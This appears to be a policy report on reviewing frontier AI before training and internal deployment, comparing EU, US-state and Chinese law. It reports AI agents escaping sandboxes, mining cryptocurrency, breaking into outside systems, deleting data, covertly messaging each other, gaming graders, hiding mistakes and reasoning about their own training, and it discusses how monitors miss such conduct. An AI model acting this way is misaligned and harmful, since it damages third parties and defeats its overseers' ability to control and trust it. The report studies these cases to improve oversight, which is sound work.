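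This section could matter more later, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with a steady income and a list of the companies it supervises. The office may also make new rules on reporting, including one that would require developers to send it their frameworks. It could not use that power to introduce a safety licence, because the Act lets it add only reporting and publication requirements, not a veto. Illinois has also adopted a framework similar to SB 53, according to Singer and colleagues.

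### China's approval before launch

China does require some AI services to get approval before public release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most general chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Although formally a filing, this works as a licence, because the service can't properly launch until the filing goes through. The provider applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which examines the documents and can test the model before passing the case to the national office. By the regulator's count, 302 services had completed the process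 by the end of 2024.

A 2024 technical document, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment has to show. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

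The provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A separate test uses questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

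These tests reveal little about catastrophic risk. The list includes content that promotes terrorism or endangers national security, so a question about making a bomb might well come up. But the tests measure whether the model gives unacceptable answers, not how much it could help a skilled person build a biological weapon, whether it could break into a computer network, or whether it would evade its developer's control. The pass mark is also too lenient for those risks. Offensive answers to one test question in ten may be tolerable, but working weapons instructions at that rate would not be. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and doesn't add a test to the filing.

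The filing requirement does not cover earlier stages either. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. The 2024 document sets rules for training data, such as requiring a provider to check at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. But the provider only shows compliance when it applies to launch, after training is over. Rules about services also do not fit well when a company publishes model weights for download.

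China's regulator has handled hundreds of AI products, helped by standard questions and fixed pass marks. This answers the common objection to approval that a regulator could never keep up with the number of products. Reviewing whether a model could cause a catastrophe would take far more expertise per model, but a regulator would have far fewer models to examine.

### Where the law leaves gaps

None of these four legal systems requires a developer to get approval or wait for an outside review before training a frontier model or using one internally. The grid shows the strongest duty at each stage, on the scale of notice, disclosure, review and approval.

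| Jurisdiction | Before training | Before or during internal use | Before release | Who can stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notice, once the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 FLOP | No separate duty to report, but Code signatories disclose internal use in the Model Report, usually at release | Disclosure to the AI Office, normally by release day | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
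| California | None for a particular run, although large developers publish a general framework | Disclosure, through confidential summaries about every three months | Disclosure, through a public report | Nobody under SB 53, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Notice of the company's identity and ownership, plus a published framework | Disclosure, through confidential summaries about every three months | Disclosure, through a public report | Nobody on safety grounds under the RAISE Act, but the attorney general can seek penalties |
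| China | None | None | Approval for most public chatbots, based mainly on their content | The internet regulator can hold up the launch |

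## What can a review before training show?

A review before training takes place before any of the model's risks can arise, while later reviews may come too late for three of them. The model can do damage during training. Thieves can copy its weights from a poorly secured data centre. The developer can end up with a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe, and must then guard it indefinitely or delete it.

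### Damage during training

During pretraining a model only predicts text, so it has little chance to damage anything. Reinforcement learning is riskier because developers now reward the model for completing tasks as an agent, running code and using other tools inside a sandbox (an isolated computer). If the sandbox has a gap, the agent can reach real systems.

While a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME, Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to explore the internal network and signs of cryptocurrency mining, according to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times, and the training logs showed that they coincided with episodes in which ROME was using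 tools and running code. ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. The researchers then tightened its restrictions and changed its training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of the behaviour to reinforcement learning runs in May and June. On 12 May an agent in training left a note on a server that supplied software to the sandboxes, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet. In late June agents gained administrator access to the server, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI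 had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these training environments. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not realise what it meant.

The model mainly responsible for the later break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a review before public release would never have applied to it.

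Other cases suggest that such behaviour is fairly common. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes agents that looked for answers through unintended channels and sometimes crashed systems. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating. Nolan describes their tasks as evaluations, so this may not be a case of harm during training. But developers test unfinished models throughout training, and a weak sandbox is as dangerous during those tests as during the training itself.

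A reviewer who asked beforehand which machines OpenAI's sandboxes could reach would have learned about the software server, because OpenAI had connected it deliberately. The reviewer might not have foreseen what the agents would do with it, since the agents exploited at least one flaw that OpenAI later had to report to the server's maker. Still, according to Fried and Sabin, many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. A reviewer can check such controls before any model exists.

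### The argument from laboratory leaks

A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses needs airlocks before it grows them, because a leak can happen long before anyone decides to release anything. The same reasoning supports reviewing the largest training runs in advance. If nobody can predict what a much larger model will be able to do, the developer should have to show that its precautions are adequate before training begins.

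A regulator could set two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, independent inspectors would watch the run, use a fixed share of its computation to test for dangerous abilities, and be able to pause it. The developer could appeal. Above the higher threshold, training would be forbidden unless a large majority of an expert board found the precautions convincing and all participating governments agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause didn't bring a sudden jump in the size of training runs. They would fall if someone discovered a way to get more ability from the same computation. Computation used on any earlier model that the new one builds on or learns from would also count, so a developer couldn't stay under a threshold by splitting one run into several.

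This rule works even if capability forecasts are poor, because it makes ignorance about a very large model a reason for caution. It also has serious drawbacks. Requiring a supermajority and unanimous governments would probably block some harmless runs, and a country that stayed outside the agreement could carry on training.

Its weaker assumption concerns models below the lower threshold. Developers would test these after training, provided the models' outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computers. ROME was much smaller than the frontier models of its time, but it got past its sandbox during training. So whether a run gives the model tools matters at least as much as the size of the run. A regulator could require a basic sandbox check for any run that trains agents, and save the full review for the largest models.

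### What a developer can show beforehand

A reviewer at this gate has more to examine than a compute estimate.

| Evidence | What a reviewer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training plan | The size of the model, the stages of training and the intended uses | Whether the developer will change the plan |
| Training data | Whether the developer has removed dangerous material | What the model will learn from the rest |
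| Sandboxes and graders | What the sandboxes can reach, and whether the graders reward cheating | Flaws that the model will find and people have missed |
| Site security | Which kinds of attacker the data centre can keep out | New methods of attack and dishonest staff |
| The previous model | Its abilities, its failures and what the developer has done about them | How far the new model will resemble it |
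| Small trial runs | How the planned training affects smaller models | Abilities and habits that appear only in the large one |
| Capability forecast | The method, the margin of error and the developer's past accuracy | The actual result |

Evidence on site security can be nearly complete before training, because the building and its staff already exist. *Certified Safe* suggests giving each data centre a security level based on the resources of the attackers it could keep out. A regulator could certify the site once and let the developer train several models there, provided none is more capable than the site's security can protect. Inspectors could also test the security with a mock theft before training starts.

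Graders deserve more attention than most of the proposals give them. A grader, which is often another AI model, decides whether the model being trained has completed a task and earned its reward. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its automated grader did not consistently flag the problem and marked some of the responses correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. Before training, a reviewer could test the graders on known examples of cheating and count how many they catch.

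The reviewer could also require specific precautions. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since cut off its models' access to the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning. These conditions would be easy to write into a permit, and inspectors could check them on the first day.

The previous model may be the best guide to what will go wrong with the next one. According to statements that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". This was in effect a review before training, but OpenAI chose the evidence itself and would decide when it had enough.

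### How scaling laws predict loss

Most of this evidence concerns the developer's preparations. The developer can only forecast what the finished model will be able to do, usually starting from scaling laws. These are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs and then extend to a larger one.

They predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

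L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The first term is the loss that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds weights and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can work out the best balance between weights and data.

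In this example, each model has ten times the weights and ten times the data of the one above it, so it needs 100 times the computation.

| Weights | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 |

A loss of 2.18 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is about the same as in a choice among nine equally likely options. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to about six options. Other data and model designs give different numbers, so each developer has to fit its own formula.

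Such predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

### Why abilities are harder to predict

Predicting a model's loss does little to help a regulator judge whether the model will be able to break into a power company's computers. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which is about hacking, so a model could become far better at hacking while its loss barely changed.

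Steady improvement at individual steps can also produce a sudden jump in the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it would succeed in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A small trial model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts, so its developer would record a score of zero and have no trend to extrapolate.

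The formula above also covers only pretraining. Much of a modern model's skill as an agent comes from reinforcement learning, and tools added afterwards can increase it further.

Forecasts of a model's ability have been accurate on some tests. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a series of small models with 1% of the computation used for their two target models. On four multiple-choice tests, they predicted the accuracy of both targets to within two percentage points. OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would do on part of a coding test from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But GPT-4 did very well on a task about judging whether a past bet had been wise, where earlier models had done worse the larger they were.

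*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance on a task closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely, so a developer might get a reassuring forecast from one reasonable set-up and an alarming one from another. A reviewer should therefore ask for forecasts from more than one reasonable set-up.

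In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a reinforcement learning run and used it to predict the model's scores up to 100,000 chip-hours. The prediction held up well on new problems of the same kind as those in training. But it required data from the first half of the run, which a reviewer who must decide before the run starts doesn't have.

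None of these studies forecast a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or escape from a sandbox. Multiple-choice questions and maths problems are convenient because even small models get some of them right.

Recent forecasts for the whole field have mostly erred in the dangerous direction, by underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd himself had predicted that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

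These forecasts were about what all developers would achieve together. A company should be better at predicting its own next run, because it knows the size of the run and has trial results. The company leaders' slight optimism fits that. But Fried and Sabin report that Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected. Safeguards with a modest margin for error would not cover a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

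### Can anyone forecast behaviour?

A capable model is much less worrying if it reliably stays within its instructions. A reviewer would therefore like to know how the model will tend to behave as well as what it will be able to do, but no scaling law predicts how it will tend to behave.

The training data offers some clues about how a model may behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the training data described AI systems behaving well or badly. Models trained on more text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers, which went against what people would want, 9% of the time instead of 45%. Later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. A reviewer therefore has some reason to check how the data portrays AI, as well as whether it contains instructions for making weapons.

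A developer could test whether this holds for its own training methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* has a suitable design. Between pretraining and the final stages, one copy of a model reads 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, another reads the same number in which they choose badly, and a third reads neither. All three then get the same reasoning training. A trial like this could show the reviewer whether good behavior survives that training, at least in a small model.

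Reinforcement learning can also introduce undesirable behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so a test of the early versions would have underestimated how often the model would do so later in the run.

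OpenAI saw something similar when it looked back at a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model. Complex forms of cheating became more common as training went on, mostly attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings or probe the limits of the available tools. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this began because it had trained agents to work in teams, and they carried the habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. A reviewer who read "team training" in the plan would have had little reason to object, since teamwork is useful and customers want it.

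A theory of how habits spread in training might let a reviewer learn more from the training plan. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for how this happens. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on a wider variety of tasks will favour strategies that work across all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work on only one. If this is right, a varied training plan would be a reason to test early for reward-seeking. The theory is new, though, and a reviewer would need to know how strong the habit will be as well as whether it will grow or shrink.

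A model may also take its own training into account. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. A model that did this could behave well in training to avoid correction, and a forecast based on that behaviour would be wrong.

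Even tests of a finished model can miss important behaviour. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its existing tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A prediction made before the model exists is unlikely to do better. Before training, a developer can currently name some behaviours to watch for but can't reliably quantify any of them.

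### An honest safety case before training

In a safety case submitted before training, the developer could make fairly strong claims about the run itself, and inspectors could check most of them. The developer could argue that the data centre will keep out specified kinds of thief, that the sandboxes have no route to the open internet, that the graders catch known forms of cheating, and that someone will notice and stop the run if these measures fail.

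Before training, the developer's claim about the model would have to be much weaker. The developer could give a range for the model's abilities, show how accurate its earlier forecasts were, and promise stronger protections if the model exceeds the range. It could not honestly claim that the finished model will be safe to use. Nuclear regulators accept similar uncertainty when they let a company start building with an incomplete design and a research programme to settle the remaining questions. For AI, the deadline for settling these questions would need to come earlier than for a reactor, because some must be settled during training, before the model gets tools.

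An unsolved problem in the previous model is a better reason to refuse a training run than a frightening forecast, which the developer could dispute and the reviewer would struggle to defend. If the previous model repeatedly broke out of its sandboxes and the developer can't explain why, a larger one trained in much the same way will probably be harder to contain. Looking at the previous model also addresses the risk of creating a model that nobody can make safe, since the reviewer can ask whether the developer has made its existing model safe.

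### What reviews at checkpoints would add

Reviews during the run would replace some of these predictions with measurements. The obvious time for a thorough review is between pretraining and reinforcement learning, when the model exists but has not had much chance to act. Reviewers could compare its abilities with the forecast and decide whether the sandboxes are still strong enough. *Certified Safe* recommends running small tests very often after that, medium-sized ones less often and the full set at regular intervals.

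OpenAI's experience supports this. The rise in cheating and unauthorised communication would have been visible in the records of the run to anyone looking for it. But OpenAI found it with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident. A reviewer in May would have had weaker tools, and might have seen a few odd episodes without recognising a trend. Even so, agents were using the software server as a message board for weeks, so a reviewer checking periodically would have had several chances to notice.

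Tests at checkpoints can't catch everything that happens between them, so a regulator might also require continuous monitoring. According to the account Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new system monitors all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it covers. That is a substantial increase, but a regulator could read the resulting records without a large testing staff of its own.

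The developer also needs a good plan for responding to alerts. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked OpenAI whether it would discard the bad episode and carry on training. If so, episodes in which the model cheated without getting caught would remain in training and gradually teach it to fool the monitor. OpenAI's Micah Carroll replied that the company was trying to be careful about this but still had details to work out. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret and never letting the developer train against them.

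If a review finds that an unwanted behavior appeared halfway through the run, the developer can also return to an earlier saved checkpoint and train the model differently from there. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had to rewind part of its Mythos model's training after an alignment mistake. Rewinding wastes computation, but far less than starting again. Pauses needn't be ruinous either. OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and was nevertheless rolling it out by early September.

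Checkpoint reviews do little about theft, so the developer still has to secure the site before the run begins.

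## What can a review before internal deployment show?

A company's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model for work. Before they start, reviewers can rely on tests of the model itself instead of forecasts. But the company will be impatient to start using it, since a model that is good at AI research could help build the next one.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced models internally first, and perhaps to keep some of them in-house permanently. The leading company could use its best model to extend its lead, which gives it a reason to withhold that model from customers. A review before public release would not cover a model that the company never released.

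### Harm without customers

Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" models, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. If a company used such a model for AI research, including safety research, the model could weaken the tests meant to catch it or pass its goals on to its successor, while gaining access to more of the company's computers. There is little direct evidence of deliberate sabotage like this. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

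People inside the company could also misuse a model. Internal versions may lack the public product's safeguards, so an employee might get help with a cyberattack that the public product would refuse. Stix and colleagues also consider misuse of power by the company itself. If its research sped up sharply in secret, it could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

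Internal use also makes theft easier, because more people, machines and AI agents can reach the model. Giving outside testers access creates another route for theft. One such tester, METR, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing models before public deployment was not an adequate way to manage these risks. Such tests can't catch a model that misbehaves while staff are already using it, and the public learns nothing from them about a model that the company keeps secret. Regulation in other industries also starts before a product launch. Stix and colleagues found that rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides commonly limit who may handle them inside the organisation and for what purpose.

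By October 2026 the argument had spread beyond AI safety organisations. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice brief, called for safeguards on "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as on releases. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) made the same point about that summer's incidents, which happened during research and testing, before any customer had the models.

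### Research at twice the speed

A company that uses AI to speed up its research may also move too fast for the people supervising it to keep up. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computation and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

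The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

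METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

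If AI progress doubled in speed, an eleven-week review would span about five months of progress at the old rate, and each of California's quarterly summaries of internal risk would cover about six months. Outsiders who look only at released models may not notice the change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone leave room to claim that the pace has hardly changed since 2024, apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make this much harder to believe.

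Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other AI companies. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

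The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report show why the hidden details matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

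The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. If crossing such a threshold is to trigger a legal review, someone other than the company should decide borderline cases.

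### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. It found three cases in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. It later discovered a fourth, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

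All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. The instructions gave Claude a fictional target and said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that customers' versions have. The details in the table come from Anthropic.

| Model | Status | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
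|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Production model | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
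| Research model | Internal | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous proof. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued attacking in most reruns.

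Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody asks Claude to attack anything. It found no sign in these cases that the models hid evidence, worked together or pursued goals beyond their task. It also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, so they were partly a failure of ordinary computer security. Still, a reviewer before internal deployment would want to know that these models could do real damage for 10 to 34 hours in a single run only because they misunderstood what their task allowed.

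*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so isolation would not have helped. The model invented people to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In a much less serious incident than the break-ins, Claude got around a paywall during an internal statistics project to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says that Claude did not reach any individual voter's records. Safeguards on hacking exercises would miss this kind of misbehaviour because it happened during everyday work.

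### Which of OpenAI's models were public?

Most of the OpenAI incidents with a known model also involved models that customers could not use. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in and the one that took the hospital data were both internal, and the models that hid mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol were unfinished versions of a product.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that nobody told the Australian government until September. MacCarthy and Beier count attacks on Australian and American government websites among the incidents involving unreleased models. It is harder to tell whether the agents that edited the German wiki ran on unreleased models, because companies also evaluate public ones.

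These incidents differ in how well they support a review before internal deployment. The review would have come too late to prevent those that happened during training. It also could not easily have come before the tests, because a reviewer needs test results to make a decision. It would mainly have affected what the company did next, such as giving the same model to more staff or connecting it to more systems.

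### Means, motive and opportunity

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models. METR asked what harm an agent could do, why it might try and whether it would get the chance, according to *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's own account. These questions about means, motive and opportunity also work well for a review before internal deployment.

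Capability tests can show whether a model can break into a network, carry out AI research or evade a monitor. The reviewer should test the version that staff will use, with the same tools. Results from a public version with all its safeguards on would underestimate what an employee, or the model itself, could do. If the model is too weak to cause serious harm even in this form, the review can be short.

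An alignment assessment examines whether a model stays within its instructions when breaking them would help it finish a task. To learn why the model acted as it did, testers can read its reasoning, question it afterwards and look for signs in its internal activity that it doesn't believe what it is writing. They can also return to a point in an earlier run, change one fact and see whether the model acts differently. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, hints that nobody had authorised an attack made the model much less likely to proceed with it. None of the original instructions had said which systems were off limits, so the assessment also revealed an easy way to improve them.

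**Opportunity.** The company can tell the reviewer which permissions it plans to give the model. A model that suggests code for an engineer to check has much less opportunity to misbehave than one that runs overnight and can change training code, start copies of itself and reach the internet. The reviewer can also attack the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour. METR says its staff spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, run with Redwood Research, had the same result. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the systems it was using, but METR has not checked this.

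Evidence about a model's opportunity is more reliable than evidence about its motives or abilities, because a reviewer can inspect the model's permissions directly and the company can change them. Reviewers have to infer the model's motives from its behaviour, and its measured abilities may rise when somebody finds a better way to use it.

Records from earlier models can help with all three, but they have to be records of what the models did. According to METR, the internal evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 conclusions on automated research consisted of research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. People are also poor judges of whether a model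 speeds them up.

Even good records can mislead a reviewer about the next model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 unusually bad on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, so the behaviour of earlier models would have made it look safer than it was. In a simulated version of the test that went wrong, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, so Mythos 5's record would have made them look worse than they were. A reviewer could use old records to decide what to test, but shouldn't give a new model its predecessor's permissions just because nothing had gone wrong with the predecessor.

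### When the model thinks it is being tested

An alignment assessment is meant to show what a model will do when the consequences are real. Its most serious weakness is that a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well until it passes and then act differently once deployed. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had the unredacted text.

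In a recent simulation by Anthropic, whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a harmful action, the model had first stated, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. The models may therefore have been harmless, like a person who shoots someone in a video game, and the 30% figure would then overstate the danger. But Mythos 5 had also said that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. If the newer models could make the same mistake, the 30% figure is a fair warning. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because the models' statements were true there.

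Here, believing they were being tested seems to have made models more willing to do harm. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better in a test than in real life. A reviewer who adjusted every score to correct for that would therefore sometimes adjust it in the wrong direction.

Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 about its attack. The model admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This counts against interviews as a way of reviewing models, since a government reviewer is an outside observer. The model's answers were inconsistent in other ways too, so the finding doesn't prove that it planned to deceive anyone.

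Anthropic's ordinary pre-release tests had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs of simulation and signs of reality. It has now added one, but it expects that other gaps remain and calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

A reviewer can partly avoid this problem by watching the model do real work under tight restrictions. A week of supervised coding would contain fewer signs of artificiality than a week of invented emergencies, but also fewer temptations, so a clean record would support only a modest increase in permissions. Monitoring has to continue regardless, and it must not rely on the model's own account of its actions. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack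 because that reasoning led it to misclassify the damage as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, although Anthropic was testing them on incidents it already knew about.

### What companies check already

Google's rule that an internal body must approve some high-risk internal uses comes closest to a written requirement for review before internal deployment. Google's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of the documentation such a review might involve.

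OpenAI paused its model for long tasks only after internal use had begun. This shows that a company can reverse an internal deployment, but also that the earlier tests had not prevented this one.

Anthropic has published assessments of risk from its internal models and invited METR to criticise them, but the criticism tends to arrive late. METR's judgement on the models Anthropic had in mid-July appeared on 5 November, when Anthropic already had newer ones. METR has also evaluated individual models before deployment, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These reviews don't give outsiders the power to stop a company from using a model internally.

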